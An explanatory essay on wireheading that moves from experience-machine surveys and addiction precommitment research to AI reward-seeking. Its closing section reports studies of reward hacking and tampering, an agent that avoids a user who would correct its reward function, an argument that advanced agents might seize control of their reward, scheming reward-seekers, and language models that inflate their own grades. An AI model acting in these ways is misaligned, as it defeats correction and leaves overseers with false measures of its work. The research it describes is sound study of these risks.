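
Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, left out the simulated life and described a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high. Respondents at a Chinese university considered a future in which every sentient being is connected to one, and only 5.3% called it a good future that we should want to achieve. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to wireheading in the strict sense. However, the respondents were judging a future for everyone, not choosing for themselves, and some may have imagined that endless bliss would be boring, although by definition it would not be.

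In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, while 53% accepted a pill that gave the pleasure without changing how they perceived the world. Someone who took the pill would still have their own job and friends, though they might feel pleasure when it was inappropriate, such as at a funeral. A pill is also more familiar than the machine, which could explain some of the difference. But the result suggests that many people don't object to unearned pleasure as long as they can keep the rest of their lives.

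### Changing the question

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. If they care about reality as much as Nozick thought, they should want to get out.

Felipe De Brigard tried this on 72 American undergraduates and published the results in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells his story, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life has been a computer program. In the wording quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), the machine was meant for someone else, and you can either go back to your real life or stay connected and forget the conversation. De Brigard told a third of the students nothing about their real lives, a third that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In another version, he said only that real life was nothing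 like the life they knew.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove other sources of bias. He gave each first-year marketing or philosophy student one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's original. In the scenario he considered least biased, students advised a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half more.

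Weijers later surveyed American adults online and gave the wording in a set of conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018). Weijers asked respondents to imagine that they had tried a machine before and that someone was now offering them a permanent place. Inside, they would meet improved versions of their favourite people, but no real people. Weijers told them to ignore the effect on anyone else, assume that the machine always worked, and say what would be best for themselves. A second group read the same text with the added detail that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not the respondents accepted the offer.

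| Situation | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 students | 16% |
| Boris, after half a life in a machine | About 80 students | 55% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 students | 46% |
| Already inside, really in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Already inside, really rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Already inside, real life completely different | Students | 59% |
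| Permanent place, family and friends outside | 140 adults | 42% |
| Permanent place, family and friends in their own machines | 101 adults | 68% |

The first two rows come from Weijers's 2014 paper, the next four from De Brigard and the last two from Weijers's slides. The share choosing the machine ranges from 16% to 87%, so these results don't support a general claim that people would refuse it.

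### Is it only a preference for the status quo?

De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are. Someone with this bias will stay where they already are, whether that is inside the machine or outside it.

The 87% who stayed in the machine are poor evidence of status quo bias, though they are often cited for it. The alternative was a prison, so a hedonist without that bias would have stayed too. The version in which De Brigard said nothing about real life is a fairer test, and there 54% chose to leave. With only 24 students, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Even so, if these students were simply attached to the life they knew, it is hard to see why so many would give it up for one they knew nothing about.

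Another explanation, offered by the philosopher Basil Smith in 2011, is that leaving the machine means losing every friend and place you remember, and it is not irrational to want to keep them. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, points out that this explains De Brigard's results as well as status quo bias does. It could also explain why no more students chose to leave for a fortune in Monaco than for an undescribed life, since they would have known nobody there.

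Weijers's experiments separate the explanations better because he changed the scenario in steps. In his slides, he attributes 16 percentage points of the gap between Nozick's scenario and Boris's to removing distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to the stranger having already spent half his life in a machine. Only the last step tests the effect of the status quo on its own, and its result is the least certain. In the 2011 run, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had already spent half his life in one, compared with 48% of 93 students when he had not. That difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and it seems to have been much smaller in the later run.

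The effect of asking about a stranger instead of oneself is also difficult to interpret. Weijers thinks we judge more rationally when we are less involved. But we may also care less about whether a stranger achieves anything and more about whether he is comfortable, just as people often buy chocolates for their friends while trying to eat fewer themselves.

### Fear, disbelief and other people

Weijers also asked the students in his 2014 study to explain their choices. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the description, for example that it might break down or fail to provide the promised pleasure. Others said they had responsibilities, although Nozick had ruled that reason out.

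People's answers can also be inconsistent. In earlier surveys, some people who refused the machine themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. Some defenders of Nozick's argument replied that trained philosophers are immune to such biases. Guido Löhr tested this claim in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* by giving philosophers several versions of the scenario. Their answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or ignored part of the scenario, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

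Some disbelief is reasonable. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw argues that an ordinary person who suddenly found himself running up mountains and writing like Proust would notice something odd. To prevent this, the machine would have to alter his memory and character so much that he might no longer be the same person. Refusing to plug in would then be like refusing to die, which a hedonist has good reason to do. Nozick's defenders can reply that we are supposed to imagine that the user survives, but people may not imagine this even when told to.

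These may not be people's real reasons, since people can invent a justification after choosing. The 2018 survey gives stronger evidence about the role of other people because Weijers changed only what had happened to the respondents' families and friends. This change raised acceptance from 42% to 68%, and he concludes that other people matter more to us than reality does.

But this doesn't help the hedonist much. Both groups could expect pleasant simulated friends in the machine, and they differed only in whether they had real friends to lose by entering. If respondents had cared only about how friendship felt, having real friends should have made little difference, except that life outside would be lonelier without them. At least some respondents probably valued their actual friends, or couldn't follow the instruction to ignore what those friends would feel. The survey can't show how many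 respondents each explanation applies to.

Still, 32% refused even though everyone they loved had gone. They may have valued reality itself, but some could have been attached to their homes or afraid of the machine.

### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers test whether reality itself matters by comparing two lives that feel identical from the inside. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. A second businessman has the same experiences, but everyone is deceiving him for their own gain. A hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good for the men living them, and most people find this hard to accept.

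*Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) reports a survey in which more than 90% of respondents said that a stranger choosing between two equally pleasant lives should choose the real one. But the survey did not offer the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses a further difficulty. Suppose someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true must choose between a real life and a simulated one, each containing 100 units of pleasure. If hedonism is false, contact with reality is worth another 20 units, so the real life has an expected value of 101 and the simulated one 100. Even this person should choose the real life, because they give up no pleasure by doing so. Their choice therefore can't show whether people would give up any pleasure for contact with reality.

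Nozick's original machine doesn't have this problem, because people have to give up pleasure to stay outside. But it has the other problems, and no survey so far avoids both this problem and the others.

### Does wanting reality make it good for us?

Hedonists can accept that people want to live in the real world and still deny that reality is good for them in itself. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. On his view, we come to want contact with reality because it has usually led to pleasure. Similarly, a miser first wants money for what it can buy, then comes to want it for its own sake. The miser's desire is real, but it doesn't show that unspent money does him any good. In the terms used earlier, contact with reality would be a proxy for pleasure, and people would refuse the machine because they had become attached to the proxy.

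In a 1989 discussion of the machine, Nozick argues that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He says he never meant that reality is good because we want it. He gives the example of a parent, since few of us would wish our children a happy life in which their partners secretly betrayed them and their friends sneered at work they pretended to admire. A person deceived in this way wants to be loved as well as to enjoy it, and he enjoys it because he thinks he is loved.

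This answers the charge that Nozick confuses what people want with what is good for them. It doesn't refute Silverstein, because a hedonist can explain our reaction to the deceived child the same way as our reaction to the machine. We have learned that betrayed people usually find out and suffer. But many people still think the deceived life is worse after being told the child will never find out, and Silverstein has to attribute this to a desire for pleasure that they don't know they have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has shown that such desires exist.

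Rejecting hedonism doesn't settle whether anyone should plug in, either. Some theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, so they seem to recommend the machine to the minority of people who want it. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) therefore questions the common assumption that the machine is a problem only for hedonists.

### What can a refusal on paper predict?

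Smith also objected that people filling in a survey can't put themselves in the place of someone who really faces the choice. This may not matter to philosophers who want calm judgements about value, but it matters a great deal for predicting behaviour. Weijers's respondents only imagined having tried the machine and found it vastly more enjoyable than normal life, whereas the patients who asked for more current had felt the pleasure it gave them.

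A survey is therefore evidence of what people choose before plugging in, based on their current values. Even that choice varies between people. In Weijers's 2018 data, people who were more interested in virtual reality or had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine. He tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression is plausible, though, because a depressed person has less pleasure to give up and more distress to escape.

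Some people do choose partial versions of the machine. Nozick mentions that critics of psychoactive drugs see them as local experience machines. *Paladins with muscle cramps* (Uszkai, Socaciu and Cernea, 2022) compares the machine with online role-playing games, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) compares it with Second Life, a virtual world in which some users find meaning and fulfilment. But players can log off, and real people control many of the characters they meet, so players keep much of what Weijers's respondents were reluctant to lose.

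Heavy drug use involves a greater loss, but it doesn't show that people who refuse the machine in a thought experiment would accept it in real life. Few drug users accept an offer like Nozick's. They choose one dose at a time, often for relief, and nobody guarantees them a lifetime of pleasure. A person could sincerely refuse the machine and still become addicted through a series of smaller choices.

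Users of Nozick's first version of the machine also choose more than once, because they come out every two years and decide whether to go back. By then they have felt what it offers, and their friends outside have lived without them for two years. In Weijers's 2014 study, 9% of the students who refused said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". They expected that once they had gone in, they would not want to come out.

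## How do people avoid a reward they expect to trap them?

Many people refuse heroin because they expect to enjoy it. Heroin is so pleasant that a person who tries it may come to want it more than the things they care about now. Like the students who dreaded coming out of Nozick's experience machine every two years, people who refuse heroin are thinking about what they will want afterwards.

### Judging the future by present values

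Suppose a woman imagines her next year with heroin and without it. With heroin, her reward signal would total 2,000 units, but she would lose her job and rarely see her children. Without it, the signal would total 1,000 units, and she would keep her job and her time with her children. A planner that added up reward would choose heroin. She judges each year by how much she now values what would happen in it, so she refuses. She still predicts the 2,000 units, but she counts them against heroin because such a large reward suggests how hard it would be to stop.

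She doesn't need to be certain that she would become addicted. If trying heroin would give her 50 units of pleasure and addiction would do her 1,000 units of harm, she should refuse whenever the chance of addiction is above 5%. Anthony and colleagues' figure for heroin was 23%.

Hibbard refuses methamphetamine for the same kind of reason. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he suggests building artificial agents that, like him, judge outcomes by their model of the world instead of by the reward they would receive.

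Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI modelled on the brain might behave, adds an explanation based on learning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he distinguishes the reward signal from a person's desires, which gradually change when a reward differs from what the brain predicted. Reading about heroin delivers no reward and causes no prediction error, so a person can know that heroin is intensely rewarding without feeling drawn to it. Byrnes compares this to blocking. Once a child has learned that sweets are rewarding, the sweets already predict the pleasure. When the child later learns about the brain signals behind that pleasure, no error remains to make the signals desirable in themselves.

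He also distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, where someone wants more reward if nothing else changes, from a strong one, where they want only reward. Almost everyone has the weak drive, since people like to feel good, but other desires can outweigh it.

In this account, it matters which reward a person experiences first. A post in *AGI and Wireheading*, a forum discussion, says that a parent would be horrified to neglect their family for brain stimulation, but someone already addicted to it might be horrified to give it up for a family. The post also suggests that a single experience of wireheading is enough to addict someone. This is too strong if it is meant to include drugs, because most people who try heroin don't become dependent. *Reward button alignment* makes the safer claim that people become addicted by trying drugs, not by learning that they exist.

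People who judge by their present values can still accept some changes to them. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He expects some AI agents to protect their goals in a similar way.

### When foresight fails

This protection works only if a person recognises the trap beforehand. Parkinson's patients have little reason to expect their medication to cause a gambling problem unless a doctor warns them. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* points out that learned values are least reliable for options the learner has never tried, because the learner has to judge those options by their resemblance to familiar ones. To someone who has never gambled, a betting app may look like any other game.

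Experience doesn't fully prevent people from underestimating their future cravings. In 2008 Michael Sayette and colleagues asked smokers to predict how much money they would need to put off a cigarette during a later session, when they would be craving one. Smokers who weren't craving when they made the prediction underestimated the amount. People who have just smoked may therefore plan to quit without realizing how strong the urge will be.

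### Why people change their minds as a reward gets closer

A person's choice can also reverse without any drug changing their values. Psychologists often describe how delay reduces the value of a reward with a formula called hyperbolic discounting:

*value = amount / (1 + k × delay)*

The constant k measures how steeply the value falls. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can choose between 50 units of reward on one day and 100 units three days later.

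| Days until the smaller reward | Present value of 50 | Present value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

Ten days before the smaller reward is available, the person prefers to wait for the 100. Their preference reverses two days before the smaller reward, and once they can have it immediately, they value it twice as much as the larger one. If rewards instead lost 20% of their value with each day of delay, the 100 would always be worth slightly more than the 50, and the person would never change their mind.

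A k of 1 per day is far too high to describe most human choices about money. In 1999 Kris Kirby and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.025 for people addicted to heroin and 0.013 for people who didn't use drugs. At those rates, a person addicted to heroin would need about $88 in a month to give up $50 today, and a person who didn't use drugs would need about $70. Steep discounting may lead people into addiction, but it may also result from addiction.

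### Pigeons that committed themselves

A person who can predict the reversal can precommit, which means acting now to remove or penalise an option they expect to choose later against their present judgment. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green showed in 1972 that pigeons can do something similar. When the birds could choose between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second delay, they nearly always took the smaller, immediate reward.

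Rachlin and Green then gave the birds an earlier choice between two keys. One led to the same two options, while the other led only to the larger, delayed reward. When the wait after this earlier choice was short, the pigeons preferred the key that kept both options open, then took the smaller reward. When the wait was longer, they increasingly chose the key that removed the temptation. With k at 1 per second, the formula predicts they will switch once the smaller reward is more than three seconds away.

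In an experiment published in 1974, the psychiatrist George Ainslie gave pigeons a separate way to commit in advance to waiting for a larger reward. If a pigeon pecked a red key, it got a small amount of food at once, and if it held back, it got more food later. Most birds pecked the red key on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then let them peck a green key beforehand to prevent the red one from lighting up. Three of the ten birds consistently did so, and they did not keep pecking it when it no longer blocked the red one.

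These birds probably didn't know they had a problem with self-control. They only needed to prefer the larger reward at the earlier moment and learn which key led to it. *Avian Emotions* suggests that frustration may also explain why pigeons choose badly when an immediate reward is in front of them. If so, the green key may have helped by removing a frustrating sight.

People can sometimes commit themselves without any device. In *Intertemporal bargaining in habit* (2017), Ainslie argues that people treat a present choice as a test case for how they will choose in future. In the example above, one day before the smaller reward, the 50 is worth 25 and the 100 is worth 20. But suppose the person faces three more such choices at ten-day intervals and believes they will decide all four the same way. The smaller rewards are then worth 33.0 in total and the larger ones 33.5, so the person prefers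 to wait. This kind of resolve is fragile. After one lapse, a drinker may conclude that he will always give in, which leaves him less reason to refuse the next drink.

### Deposits and self-exclusion

Physical distance from a temptation is a simple form of precommitment. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the example of a student who goes to the library to write a paper. Other methods make the tempting choice expensive. In a trial published by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman in 2010, a bank in the Philippines offered smokers a savings account. Customers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave their money to charity.

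Only 11% of the smokers who got the offer opened an account. The share who passed the test was three percentage points higher among all smokers who got the offer, including those who declined, than in a control group. The difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months, when no money was at stake. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it raised the success rate among those who accepted by about 27 percentage points. Even so, roughly two-thirds of those who opened an account lost their deposits.

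Gamblers can ask a casino or website to refuse their bets, which is called self-exclusion. In Britain, a single registration with the GAMSTOP scheme covers all licensed gambling websites, and people can't cancel it before the period they chose ends. Few gamblers use such schemes. By one estimate, between 0.6% and 7% of problem gamblers in Canada had signed up, depending on the province.

In 2010 Sarah Nelson and colleagues reported on 113 people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most had since gambled less and had fewer problems. But half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino after signing up got in at least once, so the casinos' enforcement can't explain all of the improvement. Some may have improved because they had already decided to change, but the study had no control group to test this.

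### Medicines that punish, block or weaken the urge

Disulfiram stops the body from fully breaking down alcohol, so anyone who drinks while taking it soon becomes flushed and sick. Taking a tablet at breakfast, when the evening's temptation is still hours away, makes drinking that evening much less attractive. The weakness of this method is that people can skip the next day's tablet. In a 1986 trial of 605 men by Richard Fuller and colleagues, only about a fifth took their treatment reliably, and disulfiram did not significantly increase the number who stayed abstinent for a year.

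In 2014 Marilyn Skinner and colleagues pooled 22 trials and found that disulfiram helped only when patients knew whether they were taking it. Disulfiram works largely by threat, so this result is harder to attribute to a placebo effect than it would be for most drugs. In a blind trial, people taking a placebo fear the same reaction to alcohol, which can hide the drug's deterrent effect, though open trials can exaggerate it.

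Many people of East Asian descent have a gene variant that causes a similar reaction to alcohol. It gives strong but incomplete protection against alcoholism. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues found that the share of Japanese patients with alcoholism who carried one copy of the variant rose from 2.5% in 1979 to 13% in 1992. The variant can't have spread that quickly, so changes in Japanese drinking habits probably led more people to drink despite the discomfort.

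Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors and makes alcohol less rewarding for some people. According to a 2023 review by Melissa McPheeters and colleagues, about 11 people have to take it to prevent one from returning to heavy drinking. It can also block the high from heroin almost completely. Daily tablets have done little better than a placebo in trials because patients stop taking them, but an injection lasts about a month, which seems easier to keep to than a daily decision. In a 2011 Russian trial of 250 people, the typical patient on the injection was free of opioids in 90% of weeks, compared with 35% on placebo. But patients have to be off opioids before they start, and they lose their tolerance, so a relapse after the injection wears off can be fatal.

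Newer trials have tested semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity. It imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. NEJM Clinician's *Randomized Trial Supports Semaglutide* notes that the brain's reward system contains many GLP-1 receptors, so the drug might also reduce craving for alcohol. If it does, a person who wants to stop drinking could use it to weaken an urge they don't want.

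Mette Klausen and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen in *Once weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (2026). About 100 people with obesity and alcohol use disorder received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks, and all had cognitive behavioural therapy. According to AJMC's *GLP-1s Reduce Heavy Drinking Days in Patients With Obesity, Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026), the share of heavy-drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 on placebo, a difference of about four days a month. NEJM Clinician describes a smaller fall on placebo, from 17 heavy-drinking days a month to 13, so the two accounts may use different measures.

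The patients on semaglutide had more stomach and bowel problems, so some of them may have guessed which treatment they were getting. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company that makes the drug, helped fund the trial. Psychiatric News' *GLP-1 Drug Significantly Reduces Problem Drinking in Individuals With AUD, Obesity* cautions that the drug still needs to be tested in people without obesity. In an earlier trial by Klausen's group, exenatide, an older drug of the same type, did not reduce heavy drinking overall, although it seemed to help the patients with obesity.

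It is also uncertain whether these drugs work by reducing craving. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), a nine-week American trial, people on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) describes a 50-person trial of semaglutide tablets, which reduced heavy drinking days but did not significantly reduce the craving people felt when shown alcohol cues. A drug that weakened Berridge's "wanting" should have reduced that craving, though a trial this small could have missed the effect.

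### Taboo, law, price and other people's ruin

Most people who avoid heroin do so without signing a contract or taking a medicine. Another poster in *AGI and Wireheading* argues that people find wireheading repellent because society has trained them to. This is compatible with Byrnes's account, since a person's present values include what they have learned from others. Evolution may also have helped. Brian Tomasik notes that animals that care more about false reward signals than about food or sex leave fewer descendants, but he isn't sure that this is why wireheading is uncommon. Heroin is a little over a century old, so natural selection has had little time to produce a specific defence against it.

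People can learn from someone else's addiction without trying the drug. The basketball player Len Bias died after using cocaine in 1986, and in the following years more American high-school students saw cocaine as dangerous and fewer used it. Jerald Bachman and colleagues pointed out in 1990 that students did not find cocaine any harder to get during this time. This suggests that fear of the drug mattered more than supply, although a survey can't prove it. Such knowledge may fade when a generation grows up without seeing the damage.

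Laws and prices can protect people who don't foresee the trap. A 2009 review by Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues implies that raising alcohol prices by 10% reduces drinking by about 5% overall, but heavy drinking by only about 3%. Higher prices may therefore do more to prevent heavy drinking than to stop it. Prohibition in the United States had a larger effect. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimate that alcohol consumption at first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70% as illegal supply grew. Prohibition also exposed drinkers to poisonous alcohol and made criminals rich.

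Social ties can also help people who are already addicted. Heyman observes that when illegal drug use spread to American colleges and wealthier neighbourhoods in the 1960s, the new users more often had jobs and families, and these pressures usually led them to stop eventually. People with more to lose have stronger reasons to stop, but they may also have been less vulnerable to begin with.

### If commitment helps, why do so few people choose it?

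In 2015 Scott Halpern and colleagues offered American smokers different payments for quitting. When the programme paid rewards of up to about $800, 90% accepted, but only 14% did when they had to put down $150 of their own money first. This low take-up seems to suggest that people don't really want to be bound. Among everyone offered each programme, whether or not they accepted, 16% quit for six months with the rewards and 10% with the deposits, compared with 6% of those who got only the usual help. However, the researchers estimated that among people willing to accept either offer, deposits worked better than rewards by about 13 percentage points.

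Some smokers who refuse a deposit may not want to quit, and others may be too confident that they can do it alone, but refusing can also be sensible. A smoker with a one-in-three chance of quitting would lose $100 of a $150 deposit on average, so the contract is worthwhile only if it improves that chance enough. Deposits are therefore useful for a minority but a poor replacement for rewards or cheap treatment.

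People can also evade a commitment by skipping a tablet or driving to a casino in another state. But a barrier that people can get past can still help by delaying the reward. In the worked example, a person who could have 50 now or 100 in three days would take the 50. If a barrier delayed the 50 by more than a day, they would choose the 100 instead. Similarly, a self-excluded gambler with a long drive to the next casino has time to turn back. A barrier helps much less if the person can have it removed at once, as Portenoy's patient could when she demanded her stimulator back.

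## What does the human record suggest about reward-seeking in trained AI?

Whether an artificial agent would refuse a tempting reward, as many people refuse heroin, depends on how it compares its options. Theorists analyzed several agent designs years before anyone could test the question on a capable AI system.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward given in training without doing what the designers intended. A coding program might, for example, recognise the test questions and print the expected answers. Reward tampering is the kind of reward hacking that alters the mechanism which produces or records the reward, as when the program rewrites the tests. Both terms describe what a system does, whatever its reasons. Reward-seeking means choosing an action because it is expected to yield reward. A system can tamper with its reward out of something like habit, without seeking reward.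 A reward-seeker may also do the work as intended for as long as that yields the most reward.

### An agent that can edit what it sees

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to alter those observations. They considered four ideal agents with unlimited computing power, which differ mainly in what they try to maximise.

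The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Its only doubt is whether the box exists. Suppose it puts that probability at P and expects an average reward of r from ordinary work. Using the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because a world without a box might happen to pay the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box once

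*P > 1 / (2 − r)*

If ordinary work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent must be more than 67% sure of the box before it switches, and if the reward is 0.9, more than 91% sure. A higher reward for ordinary work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is as sure as it needs to be.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box, to fake the observations that count as reaching its goal. An agent that wants to predict its observations uses it to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone, because it can't learn anything about the world from a program it wrote.

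Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and take in information. In the special case they analyse, an agent whose code can be changed by the environment behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because only a change to its code could end its perfect reward. An agent that plans far enough ahead would protect its supply of reward, unlike Olds's hungry rats, which gave up their only meal of the day for the next pulse of current.

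### Hibbard's dogs

Hibbard's reply in *Model-based Utility Functions* starts from his own motives. He can't see or hear his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on a model of the world built from past observations. If he watches a film, he sees things that aren't happening, but he knows this, and the film doesn't change what he believes about the dogs.

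An agent built on the same plan would first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model. It would gain nothing by faking its observations, because the model would show that they were fake. But designers have to say what they care about before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as a person's name and photograph, and having it look for a match in the model. He supports the proposal with two simple examples and doesn't claim a general proof.

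Everitt and Hutter found a gap in Hibbard's proposal to base utility on a model of the world. The state of the world includes the agent's own sensors and reward counter, so a utility function could depend only on whether the counter reads 1, and the agent could satisfy it perfectly by deluding itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that basing utility on the state of the world is no guarantee against wireheading. Hibbard told them privately that his functions were different in spirit. That seems fair, since a function about dogs, for example, is not about the counter. But then the protection comes from describing the dogs correctly, and using a model is not enough by itself.

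### Judging a plan by today's reward function

Tom Everitt and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, later distinguished two ways an agent can tamper with its reward: changing the reward function and corrupting the information that goes into it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the first with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between +1 and −1.

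| How the agent judges a plan | What it does on the grid |
|---|---|
| By the reward signal it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth +1, then collects both |
| By its present reward function, allowing for how a changed function would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring how a changed function would alter its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds |

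The first agent would accept a large fake reward. The other two have no direct incentive to do so, because they judge plans by their current function, and a plan that rewrites it scores badly, or no better than one that doesn't.

The second agent most resembles a person who refuses heroin. It foresees that a different reward function would make it act differently later, so it protects its current one. But its current reward function is wrong, and the agent avoids the user who would correct it. The foresight that keeps people away from drugs could therefore make an AI system harder to correct. The third agent accepts correction, but it would also take no precautions against an accidental change to its reward function.

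These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for example, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

This way of judging plans also doesn't protect the information going into the reward function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite navigation that makes it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover its view with fake diamonds, like pictures taped to a camera lens. One remedy, following Hibbard, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs, but the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. Even an agent that never tampers can hack its reward if the designers specified the task badly.

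### What if the reward is the only clue?

Designers often can't write down what they want, so they reward the agent when they are satisfied and leave it to work out why. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an ideal agent rewarded this way. Suppose a person sends the agent a 1 whenever a room is clean. The agent could conclude that the person likes clean rooms, or that what matters is that the 1 gets sent. Both explanations fit everything it has seen. If it then sends itself a 1 in a dirty room, the 1 still arrives, so the second explanation still fits.

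Because no observation can rule out the second explanation, the agent has a reason to take control of the reward. Cohen and Hutter argued more bluntly in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The paper also discusses possible ways to avoid this, such as making agents short-sighted or having them imitate people, and raises concerns about each.

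Hibbard's agent avoids this problem because its designers tell it about the dogs in advance. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent has only the reward as evidence of its goal, and it already tries to maximize whatever the reward stands for. A child who gets praise for tidying a room might come to value praise, tidiness or their parents' company without choosing between theories of what praise means. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument applies to trained AI only if training produces a planner like their agent.

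### Does a learner come to want its reward?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect trained AI systems to be reward optimizers. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If a reward optimizer had been rewarded for eating pizza, it would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward alone.

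In the kind of training Turner describes, a program acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm strengthens whatever the program was computing when it scored well. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the button strengthens that processing. This can happen without the robot processing any information about the button. Human behavior seems to support the argument. Reward has shaped people's brains all their lives, yet most people would refuse a drug that offered more of it.

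Turner added a note in 2023 that limits his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a program's behaviour directly from its scores. Developers train language models with closely related methods. But the learning rule doesn't determine how the trained program makes choices. A language model trained this way can still reason in words about what its grader will check.

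Part of the disagreement comes from using "target" to mean two things. The training algorithm adjusts the program to increase reward, while the trained program aims at whatever it has learned to aim at. Even if Turner is right that the two differ in principle, a program might still learn to aim at reward.

Steven Byrnes applies his account of human desires to AI, and expects that a planner which has often received reward from a button will come to want the button pressed. His prediction weakens the comparison with people who refuse drugs, because most of them have never tried the drug they refuse. People who have tried it are a closer comparison, and some of them become dependent. We can't forecast what AI will do from their record, but it suggests that refusal beforehand is a poor guide to what happens after exposure.

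The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of reward-seeker in a 2023 report on scheming AI. One values reward on the current task for its own sake. The other seeks reward as a means to something else, perhaps to keep its developers from modifying it. Turner's argument doesn't rule out the second kind, because an AI can seek reward this way without valuing reward itself.

Training may also be unable to remove either kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader scores highly, so training doesn't penalise it. When the grader makes mistakes, such a model can outscore one that aims to do the task.

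### Models that grade themselves

Researchers ran early tests for reward tampering on models much weaker than today's. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a language model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task. The model went on to alter its own reward in a setting it hadn't trained on, though in well under 1% of attempts.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do simple arithmetic or summarise news articles. In one condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In a second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward, which made tampering as easy as possible.

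A model in that last condition can always give itself a reward of 1. Honest grading yields less unless the model's answers are perfect, and that difference favors false grading at every step. On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading.

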